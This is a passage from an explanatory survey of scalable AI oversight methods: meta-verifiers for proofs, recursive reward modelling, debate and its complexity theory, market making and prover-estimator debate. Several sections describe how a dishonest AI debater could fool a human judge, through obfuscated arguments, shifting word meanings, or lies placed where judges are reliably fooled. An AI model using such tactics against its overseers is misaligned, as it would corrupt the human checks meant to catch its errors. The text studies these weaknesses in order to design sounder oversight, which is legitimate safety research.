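Later work has kept the basic design. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) describes a verifier that earns reward when a meta-verifier finds that the verifier's analysis agrees with an expert's. The finished system reads each proof eight times and accepts it only if it passes every time. If each reading had an independent 30 percent chance of catching a certain flaw, all eight would miss it about 6 percent of the time. But a 2 percent chance of wrongly rejecting a good proof on each reading would grow to about 15 percent over eight. The system scored 82.1 on a version of F1, a measure that balances misses against false alarms, and did substantially better than OpenAI's GPT-5.5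 at a very high effort setting.

*OmniVerifier-M1* (2026) applies the idea to images. A verifier decides whether an image matches its description and explains any fault, and a meta-verifier checks that the fault is real. Training worked better when the verifier drew a box around the fault than when it explained the fault in words, provided the verdict and the explanation had separate training objectives. A box probably leaves less room for a plausible but wrong explanation.

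### Proofs and value questions

In the last rounds of Shao and colleagues' training, people gave verdicts only in spot checks. Before that, the researchers had written the scoring rules, and mathematicians had applied them at two meta-levels, to proofs and to analyses of proofs. Nobody had to add a third level by hand, because in mathematics the question is much the same at each level. "Is step 9 valid?" and "Is the critic right that step 9 is invalid?" have opposite answers, so anyone who can answer one can answer the other. A single model could therefore learn to judge both proofs and analyses of proofs. If people doubt the verifier, they can also translate a proof into a formal language such as Lean, so that a computer can check every step. For proofs, then, trained meta-critics can take over most of the human work at higher levels, as long as someone keeps testing them.

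Value questions are different, because the judge can know all the facts and still not know the right verdict. Suppose a new version of the water plan keeps a large reserve, which the city will need about once in 40 years, and pays for it by raising water bills 6 percent. One critic objects that poor households can't afford the increase. Another replies that poor households suffer most when the water runs out. Both are right, but the judge still has to decide how much each point should count, and a third critic could only offer another opinion on that.

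A plan like this also can't meet the standard that a proof can. A single valid criticism is enough to reject a proof, because a correct one has no invalid steps, but almost every plan has some real disadvantage. Saunders and colleagues note that on subjective tasks it may be impossible to produce an answer that nobody can validly criticise, unless someone first specifies how to resolve disagreements. They also warn that some questions don't get simpler when people divide them. Evaluating a climate policy may raise economic questions, which depend on predictions about the climate.

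Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, call the proof training of Shao and colleagues "debate-like". They also say that we should distrust an argument that rests on fuzzy human judgements if changing any single judgement would overturn the conclusion. A critic of an argument based on such judgements would have to show that enough of them are wrong to matter, which is harder for a person to check than one bad step.

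Developers could still train a meta-critic on people's verdicts about how to weigh bills against droughts. It would learn to predict those verdicts, including any that people gave carelessly because they had no settled view. Wen and colleagues found that critiques of critiques helped people with exam questions, but those questions had an answer key, and there is none for how much weight a drought should get. At meta-levels where people have no reliable opinion, a meta-critic has to extrapolate from the levels below, and people can't tell whether it has done so correctly.

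For value questions, trained critics mostly postpone the need for human judgement and concentrate it in fewer, more general verdicts. This can save a lot of work, because one careful decision about how much a city should pay for drought protection could guide the evaluation of thousands of plans. But if people get that decision wrong, all of those plans will have the same fault.

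## Debate: why a judge who checks one step can settle a deep question

Recursive reward modelling adds critics one layer at a time, and people have to train each layer. In debate, developers train both sides together as two copies of one model, and the sides answer each other for as many rounds as the question needs. The judge only has to tell who is right about the last small point in dispute, without following the whole argument.

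### The game

Irving and colleagues set up the game like this.

1. Two debaters see a question, and each states an answer.
2. They take turns making short statements, up to some limit.
3. A judge reads the exchange and picks a winner, perhaps whoever said the most useful true thing.
4. The winner gains exactly what the loser loses.

Only training requires debates. Afterwards the system simply states its answer.

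The rules differ from those of competitive debating. No debater has to defend a wrong answer, and both may give the same answer. Competitive judges penalise a team that leaves an argument unanswered, but here the judge should award the win to a debater who finds a single flaw, even if the opponent's other points were persuasive. Debaters also can't switch to a new proposal. In the holiday example, if Alice responds to Bali by suggesting Hawaii, she loses, because Bali was good enough to beat Alaska.

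These rules keep the debate on a single path through an enormous tree of possible arguments. The path is evidence about the rest of the tree because both debaters chose it. If Alice had a better objection to Bali than the passport, she would have used it.

This argument depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. They treat the claim as something to test, and it may hold for only some questions.

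### Halving the disagreement

One of their examples is counting the primes below 1,024. The answer is 172, but Alice says 173. The judge can add and can test one number for primality, but won't test a thousand of them.

Alice has to say how many primes lie in each half of the range, and her two numbers must add up to 173. The true counts are 97 below 512 and 75 above it, so at least one of her numbers must be wrong. She says 97 and 76. Bob picks the upper half, Alice splits it again, and Bob again picks a half for which her number is wrong. After ten splits the range contains a single number, say 1,001, and Alice has to claim that it is prime. The judge divides it by 7, finds no remainder, and declares Bob the winner.

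If Alice had said 172, she could have given true numbers in every round, and Bob would have had no false number to challenge. So whoever is right at the start can win, whatever the other side does. Doubling the range adds only one more round.

The same method works for any problem in PSPACE. A computer with m bits of memory, including its place in the program, can be in at most 2ᵐ states. If it ever returned to an earlier state it would loop forever, so a program that finishes does so within 2ᵐ steps. Alice states the result and describes the computer's memory halfway through. Bob picks the half that he thinks contains an error, Alice describes the memory at the middle of that half, and so on. After about m rounds they disagree about a single step, which the judge checks.

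With 1,000 bits of memory, the computation may take 2¹⁰⁰⁰ steps, but the debate takes only about 1,000 rounds. For a problem in PSPACE, the memory m is polynomial in the size of the question, so the number of rounds, the length of each statement and the judge's work are all polynomial. Each round also alternates quantifiers: *there is* a midpoint such that *for every* half, Alice can defend her claim. Debate of this kind can't settle problems beyond PSPACE, because a computer could find the winner by trying every possible debate one after another, which takes a very long time but only polynomial memory.

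Halving requires every step to have only one correct result. Suppose the water plan comes with a simulation that draws each day's weather at random. Alice could pick a wet day every time. No single day would be wrong, but the simulated city would never have a drought. Bob could sometimes show that the overall pattern is implausible, but Irving and colleagues doubt that such a demonstration always exists.

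### A cap on rounds and a cap on reading

Capping the number of rounds weakens debate considerably. With a cap of n rounds, debate can decide only problems at the nth level of the polynomial hierarchy.

Alice can save rounds by listing more checkpoints at a time. For a computation of a million steps, she could list 1,000 checkpoints, let Bob pick the interval between two of them, and then list the 1,000 steps inside it. This would take two rounds instead of 20. But if the computation takes 2¹⁰⁰⁰ steps and the debaters have five rounds, she would have to list 2²⁰⁰ checkpoints each time, a number with 61 digits. There may be cleverer ways to save rounds, but one that worked for every problem in PSPACE would collapse the hierarchy.

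Even two rounds of debate can find the best of 1,000 holiday destinations if the judge can compare any two, because Bob will name a better one unless Alice opens with the best. A tree of people comparing pairs, as in amplification, would need ten levels to find it. Debate loses this advantage if developers train the question-asking part of the tree to expose wrong answers.

If a debate runs out of rounds before settling the question, the best outcome is an admission that the question was too hard. Suppose two debaters, Alice and Bob, have 100 moves to establish who wins a long board game. Alice can claim that 100 moves won't be enough, but she then has to prove it by dragging the game out while Bob tries to win quickly. Irving and colleagues want judges to reward a claim of ignorance only if it survives such a challenge. Developers would notice if debaters pleaded ignorance all the time,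 but they might not notice if debaters failed to plead ignorance when they should have.

Limiting how much the judge reads weakens debate far less. Irving and colleagues imagine a 100-statement debate whose judge can take in only three statements at a time. This judge is much like an amateur at Go, who can check that each move is legal and count the final score without understanding the whole game. The PSPACE result still holds, although people might make more mistakes when judging this way.

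### Debate query complexity

In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) work out how little the judge has to read. They define the *debate query complexity* of a yes-or-no question as the smallest total number of bits a judge must read from the input and transcript in a debate where the side with the right answer can always force a win. The judge may choose each bit after seeing the previous ones, and the transcript can be any length.

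A small circuit shows how this works. Suppose a city can get through a dry summer if tank A or tank B is full, and pump C or pump D works:

(A OR B) AND (C OR D)

Both tanks are empty, pump C works and pump D doesn't, so the right answer is no. The debate starts at the output and moves towards the inputs.

1. The "no" side has to show that the AND gate gives 0. One input of 0 is enough for that, so it points to the tanks.
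2. The "yes" side now has to show that A OR B gives 1. It has to point to a full tank, and picks A.
3. The judge looks at tank A, finds it empty and decides for "no".

The judge read two choices and one input, three bits in all, and never looked at tank B or the pumps. If tank B had been full, the "yes" side would have won, because it could answer a challenge about the tanks with B and a challenge about the pumps with C.

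In general, the judge reads one bit for each level of the circuit and one for the input at the end. The judge therefore reads few bits for a wide, shallow circuit and many for a long chain in which every gate depends on the one before, such as a running total.

*Cross-examination* avoids the burden of long chains. Alice writes down the value of every gate in the circuit, and Bob names one gate whose value does not follow from its inputs. The judge reads that gate's number, which takes log₂(size) bits, and the one-bit values Alice gave for the gate and its two inputs, for a total of log₂(size) + 3 bits. Bob can also win by pointing to the final gate if its value in Alice's working contradicts the answer she is defending.

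If Alice's final value is wrong, Bob can always name a gate whose value doesn't follow from its inputs. He can go through the gates in order, starting at the circuit's inputs, and stop at the first wrong value. Every value that feeds into that gate is right, so the gate's value can't follow from them.

| Circuit | Bits read when walking down | Bits read with cross-examination |
|---|---|---|
| The four-input example, 3 gates | 3 | 5 |
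| A chain of 1,000 gates | 1,001 | 13 |
| A balanced tree of about 2²⁰ gates | 21 | 23 |
| A chain of 2²⁰ gates | 1,048,577 | 23 |

So a computation of about a million gates needs at most 23 bits, whatever its shape. In the water example, a planner could write out a running total for all 243 savings, a critic could point to line 117, and the judge would check one addition.

Writing everything down first also stops a debater from changing an answer to suit each challenge. Suppose a large tank stands on the border between the north and south of the city, and Alice leaves it out of her total. In a halving debate, she could say that the tank belongs to the south when Bob challenges the north, and to the north when he challenges the south. If she has already written out both lists, Bob can show that the tank is in neither. For computations too long to write out, Hubinger describes a version in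 which Bob questions an earlier copy of Alice, which can't adapt its answers to what she said later.

### Logarithmic reading for all of PSPACE

Cross-examination can also be applied to the judge's own computation. Suppose an ordinary debate has finished, and the judge would need a computation of m gates to reach a verdict. Alice writes out that computation, Bob points to an alleged error, and the judge reads log₂(m) + 3 bits. If m is polynomial in the number n of input bits, this is O(log n), meaning at most a fixed multiple of log n once n is large.

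This gives one half of the main theorem of Brown-Cohen and colleagues:

PSPACE/poly = {f : the debate query complexity of f is O(log n)}

The class PSPACE/poly contains the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and a hint of polynomial length. The hint may depend on the size of the input but not on the input itself.

For the other half, suppose a judge reads c × log₂(n) bits. The value of each bit can send the judge to one of two places next, so across all possible debates there are only about nᶜ places the judge could look. The debaters can skip the rounds the judge would never read, which leaves a debate of polynomial length. The hint is a table of polynomial size that lists where the judge looks next after each bit value.

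The same counting also gives a minimum. If all n bits of the input can affect the answer, the judge must read at least log₂(n) bits, because a judge who reads fewer cannot reach some of the input. If the judge may choose bits at random and be wrong up to a third of the time, this minimum falls by at most three bits.

A judge needs at least around 20 queries for an input of a million bits. Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that this is enough however complex the problem, but their method needs up to 63 if the judge's full check would take n³ gates, where n is the number of input bits. Even 63 queries is very little reading, and proving that a practical problem needs many more would be hard. A proof that some problem in NP needs log₂(n) + 6 queries would also show that it needs at least 8n gates, and the best such result they cite is about 5n.

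### What the theorems leave open

The honest debater in the PSPACE proof may have to know the state of a computer halfway through 2¹⁰⁰⁰ steps. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) gives protocols in which the honest debater needs only a polynomial number of steps, but the results on how much the judge must read again assume debaters with unlimited computing power. Real debaters may face obfuscated arguments, whose flaw neither side can find. The proofs also assume that the judge never gets the single disputed step wrong and that the debaters know exactly how the judge checks it.

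The judge's verdict is one bit whether the judgement behind it is easy or hard. In the theorem, the judge finishes by looking up one entry in the table for an AND or OR gate. In a debate about a proof thousands of pages long, the judge might have to decide whether one statement about "forgetful functors" and "left adjoints" follows from three others. Irving and colleagues think that someone who knows basic mathematics but no category theory could do this. However, they expect readers to feel uneasy about it, and they ask whether people can reliably check logic that contains words they don't understand.

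The answer must also follow from steps the judge can check. Cross-examination will find a mistake in the addition of 243 savings, but it won't find a saving left off the list unless the computation includes comparing the list with the city's records.

Other conclusions rest on many pieces of weak evidence. One debater can summarise the evidence and let the other attack any part of the summary. This works perfectly if the evidence simply adds together, but Irving and colleagues don't know whether it works when evidence combines in more complicated ways.

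### When the leaves are contested

Debaters can sometimes reduce a value question to leaf questions that nobody disputes. In a 2018 talk, Amanda Askell, who worked on debate at OpenAI, gave the example of whether it is better to save someone 20 minutes or 10. People can answer that even if they can't describe everything they want from an assistant.

The plan to pay for a drought reserve with higher water bills is a less convenient example, because judges disagree about part of it. Suppose the plan is acceptable if it meets both of two conditions. It must keep tank A or tank B, and either the higher bills must be fair or the city must be able to afford refunds for poor households. The plan keeps tank B, but the city can't afford refunds, so the answer depends on whether the bills are fair. Fifty-five percent of judges think they are.

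Neither side will argue a point it would lose, so the "no" side won't challenge the tanks and the "yes" side won't defend the refunds. Good debaters will always end up arguing about whether the bills are fair, and the verdict will depend on who is judging. A debater who always answers "yes" wins more often than one who answers "no", so training favours "yes" every time. People would then get a firm answer to a question on which they are almost evenly split.

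If the city could afford refunds, the "yes" side would point to them, and the disagreement about fairness would no longer matter. Debate can therefore be sound on a value question even when people disagree about some of its leaves, if the answer is the same however those disagreements are resolved.

Irving and Askell (2019) make a similar argument in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*. They expect people to still disagree about values even after unlimited time to think. They argue that a system should recognise questions that cause such disagreement and either choose an action that is reasonable under every view or hand the question back to people. They think doing nothing is usually a safe fallback, though not for a driver whose brakes have failed. The city's case is in between, since it can take another year to decide about the reserve, but a drought may come in that time.

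### The case for experiments on judges

Whether people judge well enough is an empirical question. Irving and Askell think of debate as amplifying a judge's strengths or weaknesses. A judge who corrects a bias once somebody points it out may reach less biased answers than they could have alone, but a judge who likes to hear the bias confirmed will reach worse ones. Debate may therefore help judges above some threshold of ability and harm those below it. Irving and Askell call this an intuition, and warn that the threshold could vary so much between questions that even strong judges fall short on many of them.

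They therefore proposed studying debates between people, with one debater telling the truth and the other lying. In 2019, AI systems couldn't debate in ordinary language. They can now, but that isn't evidence of how good the judges are.

Such experiments are hard to design. The experimenters need to know the right answer, while the judge must not, and the wrong answer has to be plausible. The debaters have to know more than the judge, and a full proof must be too long for the debate, or one side could write it out. The judge must also be able to check something, which rules out questions such as the result of a coin toss the judge never sees.

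The experimenters also need experts who can lie well. If an expert is honest by habit and lies badly, the honest debater will win for a reason that wouldn't apply to a trained AI system, and debate will look safer than it is. Honest experts can also fail. In an informal trial at OpenAI, a layperson misunderstood a question about computational complexity, the honest debater didn't notice, and the layperson believed the liar. In the next trial, Irving and Askell let a judge ask questions during the debate.

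Irving and Askell also want to know whether training improves judges, and whether people who judge well in one subject do so in others. Their model is research on "superforecasters", amateurs who predicted world events better than many professionals and kept doing so for years. If there are "superjudges" as well, developers would need a way to find them without already knowing the right answers. Developers might also need many of them. Each debate may require little reading, but Irving and Askell could not rule out needing tens of millions of short interactions with tens of thousands of people.

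Questions about values have no known correct answers to check against, but experimenters can sometimes test part of an answer. Bertrand and Mullainathan randomly assigned white-sounding or African American-sounding names to about 5,000 CVs and sent them to employers. The name significantly changed the chance of a response. Irving and Askell suggest giving people a similar choice after a few steps of debate. Nobody knows which applicants deserve a call, but most people agree that the name shouldn't matter, so experimenters could measure whether debate narrows the gap in response rates. This would be a good test of whether debate reduces a known bias, but it wouldn't show how judges should weigh considerations they all accept as relevant.

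### Market making

Evan Hubinger's *AI safety via market making* (2020) describes a variant that demands more of the judge. One model, the predictor, predicts what the judge will conclude about a question. A second model, the trader, produces the argument that would change that prediction most. The two repeat this until the prediction stops changing. The judge then reads all the arguments and gives a conclusion, which is used to train the predictor. Developers keep the predictor and discard the trader.

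The name comes from betting markets. If a trader who can change the outcome of an event still sees no profit at the current price, the price already reflects everything the trader could do. Similarly, a stable prediction should mean that no further argument would change the judge's mind. The trader must optimize only for its next move, or it would release its evidence in small pieces to collect a reward for each. *From Competition to Coordination* (2025) applies market making to groups of language models, which trade on claims until the price settles.

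In debate, the judge only has to decide which of two arguments is better, whereas in market making the judge has to reach the right conclusion from the arguments without being able to trust whoever made them. One commenter on the proposal illustrated the difference with a judge who can add only two numbers at a time. Debaters need about eight rounds of halving to add up the 243 water savings, because the judge can accept a claim about the sum of half the list unless the opponent disputes it. In market making, the judge can't accept such a claim without checking it, so the same sum would take about 240 arguments.

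Hubinger replied that the trader could quote the predictor. It could argue that the predictor gives x for the first half of the list and y for the second, and that x + y = z. If the predictor is right about all shorter lists, this argument is enough to correct its answer for the full list, and the judge only has to add two numbers. By induction, the predictor ends up right about lists of any length.

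The judge is then trusting predictions they can't check, which works only if each question leads to smaller ones. The commenter's counterexample is a predictor that defends 8 − 5 = 2 by citing 2 + 5 = 8, and defends 2 + 5 = 8 by citing 8 − 5 = 2. Amplification can fail in the same way. In debate, the opponent can point out the circle if it is short enough to fit in the transcript.

The commenter also doubted that training would converge on the truth, since a trader earns nothing once the predictor is right and might do better by choosing its arguments at random. Hubinger answered that a trader would not randomise if it optimised only for the current step and ignored how its behaviour affects the predictor, but he had no tested method for training such a trader.

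Market making has one advantage on contested questions, because its predictor gives a probability. If 55 percent of judges still thought the water bills fair after hearing every argument, the predictor should answer 55 percent, whereas debate would train the model to answer simply "yes". But those judges would have to take in every argument before answering, which is much more information than the 23 bits that settle a computation of a million gates in a debate.

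## When the debaters are limited too, and when the judge errs

In the debate about the primes below 1,024, Bob could refute Alice's false total of 173 because he knew the true count in every part of the range. If he had known only that the total was wrong, he would have had to guess which half to challenge ten times in a row, and Alice could have arranged her numbers so that he reached a false one only once in 1,024 debates. The proofs avoid this problem by giving both debaters unlimited computing power.

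### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes debates between people about physics problems. The researchers picked judges who reasoned well but found physics hard. Each judge had answered all five critical reasoning questions correctly and got at least one easy physics problem wrong. Dishonest debaters dodged questions and changed the meaning of their words partway through a debate, and the researchers changed the rules to stop each trick. They had no rule against the *obfuscated argument*, a long argument with a fatal error that neither debater can locate.

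Their simplest illustration is RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. Quick tests show that it isn't prime without revealing its factors. The honest debater presents such a test and a proof that the test works. The dishonest debater picks a number X and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false, but anyone who could reliably identify a false one could factor the number. The dishonest debater can likewise claim that some step in the honest proof is wrong but that it's hard to say which.

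Barnes and Christiano don't expect this example to defeat debate, because the honest side can explain that factors are hard to find, so failing to find one means little. They had no such answer to the physics arguments, and they give a general method for building more arguments like them. Suppose Alice must defend the false claim F that the water plan leaves the city enough water. She picks a related statement A that is about as likely to be true as false, such as that the northern wells refill within a month. She then asserts both A and "if A, then F". Since F is false, exactly one of her two statements is false in formal logic, and if nobody can tell whether A is true, nobody knows which. She splits each statement again in the same way. After ten rounds she has 1,024 statements, of which one is false.

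This is little help to a judge who sees only leaf questions. Bob can say only that each statement has about a 0.1 percent chance of being wrong. A dishonest Bob would say the same about a sound argument, and in either case a judge who checks one statement will almost certainly find it correct. The judge would have to check 512 statements to have an even chance of finding the flaw. A judge who checked every statement but wrongly faulted 1 percent of the correct ones would report about ten errors in a sound argument of this size and about eleven in the flawed one.

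The honest arguments in the physics debates were long too. One had around 30 claims with less than half of it written out. The largest disagreement over a final claim was between roughly 100 percent and 96 percent. Barnes and Christiano note that judges would often have needed 99 percent confidence to favour the honest side, which is probably too much to expect.

Bob could also try to persuade the judge that Alice's whole approach is suspicious. But an expert's reason may be that the setup feels messy to someone who has solved many physics problems, and a layperson can't check that. Amplification has a similar difficulty. If the assistant can't answer some of the sub-questions, people can't always tell whether a decomposition is good without working through the entire tree.

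Barnes and Christiano had not systematically shown the flawed arguments to other experts, so it's unclear how often a fresh expert would have found the error. They still seem right to conclude that we can trust a large argument only if random checks would find its flaws. That means the argument must either be short enough to check or stay correct unless many of its steps are wrong.

### Writing the whole argument out

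Doubly-efficient debate applies cross-examination to arguments short enough for Alice to write out in full. If solving the problem directly takes T steps, Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that the honest side needs only about T log T steps and that the number of human verdicts doesn't grow with T. Both results hold even if the dishonest side has unlimited computing power.

Under these rules Alice can't postpone the details. To show by trial division that RSA-2048 has no factors, she would have to write out around 10³⁰⁸ checks. An honest Bob can find the first wrong step in any argument short enough to write, but only if he knows what a person would say about each step, which the proof assumes.

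People do not always agree, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues also let Alice predict how opinion will divide. In their example, Alice reviews research on caffeine and learning, leaves out one study, and predicts that 75 percent of raters would find a clear flaw in that study. If Bob objects, the judge polls raters and accepts her step if the result is close enough to 75 percent.

The number of verdicts then grows with K², where K is the most that the probability of a final "yes" can change for each point that human opinion shifts. It still doesn't grow with T, but a constant number of human verdicts can be large. With the figures in the published protocol and K = 1, the judge would need about 20 million verdicts on the disputed step, and the right side would be guaranteed only a 60 percent chance of winning. Those figures presumably make the proof simple, and nobody would run the protocol with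 them.

A more basic limitation is that the debaters must be able to write out the argument in steps that people can check. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a follow-up essay, considers a model that has learned a shortcut. The shortcut may be brief, but an argument that doesn't use it could be as long as the model's training data. Suppose the shortcut takes 1,000 steps and justifying each one to a person takes another 1,000, for a million in total. Alice could avoid most of this work by writing only the first 1,000 steps and justifying whichever one Bob disputes. But Bob would then have to know which step is wrong before seeing its justification, so obfuscated arguments would become possible again.

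The essay explores a way for Bob to test whether Alice can answer such questions. He multiplies two primes and gives the result to a fresh copy of Alice. If she says it has no factors, he knows she is wrong. The test fails for puzzles where creating one with a known solution is as hard as solving one. A reader also objected that Alice could answer "I don't know", and the reply was that nobody yet knew how to make this protocol work.

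### Estimating where the flaw might be

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) no longer requires Bob to find the flaw. Alice splits her claim into sub-claims, and Bob estimates the probability that each is true. Alice then picks a sub-claim whose probability she thinks is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low. They repeat the process on that sub-claim until a person can judge what is left. If Alice named the right direction, her reward grows with the size of Bob's error. She can also earn reward along the way when Bob's probabilities for the sub-claims are inconsistent with the one he gave for the claim they came from.

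When one of 1,024 statements is false, Bob can give each a 99.9 percent chance of being true. Alice doesn't know which one is false either, so she can't reliably pick a statement on which he is off by more than about 0.1 percentage points.

Bob can do the same to an honest argument. Suppose all 1,024 statements are true and the conclusion needs every one of them. Bob can claim that exactly one is false and that it is equally likely to be any of them. He is then almost right about each statement but completely wrong about the conclusion, and Alice again has little to gain by pointing to any one statement.

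Alice therefore has to find a *stable* decomposition. If each sub-answer has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion may be wrong with a probability of at most ρ × ε. The smaller ρ (rho) is, the more stable the decomposition. A conclusion that needs all of its 1,024 statements has a ρ of 1,024. (A 2026 revision corrects an error in the original main theorem, which had defined stability through conditional probabilities.)

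With d levels of splitting, an honest Alice who can answer all the sub-claims of a stable decomposition earns at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average, whatever Bob does. For any strategy Alice uses, Bob has one that limits her average reward to about 1/ρ^(d+1) times the share of questions she answers correctly. The second guarantee doesn't need stability, so an honest Bob can still beat false arguments that are unstable. But Alice also loses with a correct argument if every decomposition she can find is unstable. Because mathematical proofs tend to depend on every step, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could prove mathematical sub-claims in Lean and use debate for the rest.

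The guarantees hold on average over many questions, so the judge can still be wrong about a particular one. Bob's strategy also has to fit Alice's, so training has to reach a point where Alice's strategy is best given that Bob will respond to it. Bob may also need a lot of computing power, because the bound on his work contains the factor 2^(3q), where q is the number of sub-claims in each split. This factor is 512 for three sub-claims, about a billion for ten, and more than 10⁸⁹ for a review of 99 scientific papers.

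### Rejecting arguments that are too sensitive

Li and colleagues' protocol can handle the 99 papers. The two sides agree in advance on how to combine sub-answers. For example, they might agree that a claim is true if most of the papers are correct and support it. A debate then goes as follows.

1. Alice answers the question.
2. She splits it into sub-claims and answers each. She loses at once if her answers don't add up to the answer she is defending.
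3. Bob calculates how sensitive the conclusion is to errors in those answers. If it exceeds a limit set in advance, Alice loses.
4. Otherwise Bob picks a sub-claim at random, with probabilities that come from the same calculation, and Alice has to defend her answer to it by splitting it again.
5. After d rounds, a person judges the one sub-claim that remains. Alice wins if the person agrees with her answer.

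Suppose Alice says that 66 of the 99 papers support her claim. If the claim is false, at most 49 do, so she must be wrong about at least 17 of the 66. If Bob checks one of those 66 at random, he will find an error about one time in four. If she says that only 50 papers support it, one wrong paper is enough to overturn the majority, and Bob would have to check all 50 to be sure.

| Papers claimed in support | Wrong ones needed to overturn the majority | ρ | Chance that one random check finds a wrong one |
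|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 50 | 2% |
| 55 | 6 | 9.2 | 11% |
| 60 | 11 | 5.5 | 18% |
| 66 | 17 | 3.9 | 26% |
| 80 | 31 | 2.6 | 39% |
| 99 | 50 | 2.0 | 51% |

The measure of sensitivity is *fractional block sensitivity*, which is the same ρ as in the definition of stability. A "block" is a set of answers whose reversal would change the conclusion. A liar who has to falsify a whole block can choose the block at random to avoid falsifying any single answer too often. At best, this keeps the rate down to 1/ρ for every answer. With 66 papers claimed, at least one particular paper must be false in about a quarter of the liar's attempts. With 50 claimed, the liar can keep the rate for each paper at 2 percent.

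Bob's probabilities are less obvious when some sub-claims matter more than others. Suppose the water plan is safe if its storage total is right and at least two of three rainfall records support its forecast. Alice claims all four sub-claims are true. Her conclusion is false if the storage claim is false or at least two of the rainfall claims are. Bob should check the storage total 40 percent of the time and each rainfall record 20 percent of the time. If the conclusion is false, he then finds a lie at least 40 percent of the time, so ρ is 2.5.

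The savings become large when the debate has several levels. If each of the 99 sub-claims rests on 99 more, and each of those on another 99, there are 99³ = 970,299 leaf questions. With a ρ of 4 at each level, one run catches a false answer with a probability of at least 1/4³, or 1 in 64. It takes 191 runs to catch it with 95 percent probability, and each run needs one human verdict. If 50 papers out of 99 were enough for Alice at every level, the chance of catching a false answer in one run could fall to 1 in 125,000.

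Bob only has to understand how the conclusion depends on the sub-claims, not which of them are false, so obfuscation gains Alice nothing. An honest Alice always wins if she can find a decomposition within the limit and answer its parts. If her answer is wrong, her chance of being caught in a run is at least 1/ρᵈ, whatever her strategy. These guarantees hold for each individual question and against any opponent, unlike those of prover-estimator debate. A single run is still a weak training signal, because a dishonest Alice with a 1 in 64 chance of being caught may win 63 times for each loss.

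### Why a better protocol would need more than verdicts

Li and colleagues also prove that, in general, no protocol can do much better with the same decomposition. Their proof compares two imaginary people whose verdicts differ only on one set of leaf questions, chosen so that the answer is "yes" for the first person and "no" for the second. A checker who asks no question from that set can't tell these people apart. For any method of choosing m questions, there is such a set from which the checker has at most an m/ρᵈ chance of asking a question. To be right 95 percent of the time with either person, the checker has to ask at least 0.9 × ρᵈ questions, or 58 when ρᵈ is 64.

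The lower bound also counts the leaf questions that Bob considers on his own, so it doesn't contradict doubly-efficient debate, which can settle the same question with a single human verdict. In such a debate, Bob may have to go through all 970,299 leaf questions before he knows where to point.

The bound needs two conditions. The leaf questions must all be different, since a person who has answered one doesn't need to answer it again. Human judgement must also be a *black box*, meaning that the debaters can get answers from it but can't see how it produces them. Some classical proof systems get around such limits by working with the program that produces the answers. Li and colleagues think it implausible that this would work for people, because it would essentially require reading the code of human judgement. They leave open whether a milder relaxation of the black-box condition could help.

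Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, face much the same limit without a second debater. They object that debate needs two models of equal ability, one of which tells the truth. In their protocols, a single model proves to a checking program that it carried out a computation correctly, and the program consults people on only a few of the judgements involved. This works if the result would stay the same despite errors in a small fraction of those judgements. When a result depends on every judgement being right, the program has to verify each one. Chen and colleagues suggest making computations more robust by rephrasing questions or taking a majority vote among several people.

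Debate is protected from obfuscation when a false conclusion requires many false parts, but this also makes the opponent less necessary, because spot checks will find one of those parts. Debate still has a practical advantage, because Alice can split her claims as she goes. Chen and colleagues' method needs a full description of the computation at the start, which would be hard to write for a question such as whether a city's water plan is good.

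### When the person at the end makes mistakes

Most of these guarantees assume that the final verdict is correct. Brown-Cohen and colleagues allow verdicts to vary in doubly-efficient debate, but still define the right answer as the typical verdict. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, model a person who can get a check wrong. The person questions one AI model, accepts its claim if it passes enough checks, and rejects it at the first failure. As with the verifier that reads each proof eight times, adding checks stops more false claims but also rejects more true ones.

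This matters a great deal for debates with several levels. Suppose the person never misses a false statement but wrongly rejects 1 percent of true ones. In the three-level debate, which has 191 runs, a true claim would survive only 15 percent of the time. For it to survive 95 percent of the time, the person could wrongly reject only about one true statement in 3,700.

The judge could instead count failures and reject the claim only if there are too many. A true claim would fail about 1 percent of runs and a false one at least 2.5 percent, so roughly 750 runs would separate them fairly well, which is still far fewer than 970,299. But like majority voting in amplification, counting failures corrects only random mistakes, so Alice can put her lies wherever the judge is always fooled.

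Small checks can still be worthwhile if they are much easier to do. In a matrix multiplication example, Zhang and colleagues find that five small random checks keep both kinds of error within their targets, while redoing the calculation with the same total effort does not. They assumed how much effort each task would take, and their simulations involved no people. Nobody has yet measured whether real judges would be reliable enough.

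### Learning from wrong verdicts

So far we have assumed that the debaters know how the judge decides, but in training they have to find out. Lechner and colleagues treat this as *online learning*, in which a learner answers a series of questions and tries to make few mistakes in total. After each debate, the debaters see the judge's verdict on the arguments they used, but never the right answer, which may differ from the verdict if they argued badly.

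Suppose two debaters face the same yes-or-no question repeatedly and have 100 possible arguments. Exactly one of these will convince the judge if the answer is yes, and none will if it is no. Each debater tries one argument per debate, so trying them all takes 50 debates. Until then, the debaters can do no better than alternate between yes and no, which gives 25 mistakes. Lechner and colleagues write d for the number of mistakes that the best learner cannot avoid when every verdict is correct, so d is 25 here. This d is unrelated to the depth of a debate.

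Now suppose the judge may give up to four wrong verdicts. A single rejection no longer rules an argument out, because it could be one of the four. The debaters have to try every argument five times, and by alternating their answers over 250 debates they make 125 mistakes. Lechner and colleagues prove that for every d there are problems like this, where k wrong verdicts force any learner to make on the order of d × k mistakes. They also give a strategy that makes at most 16 × d × k mistakes on average, so the d × k estimate is correct to within a constant factor.

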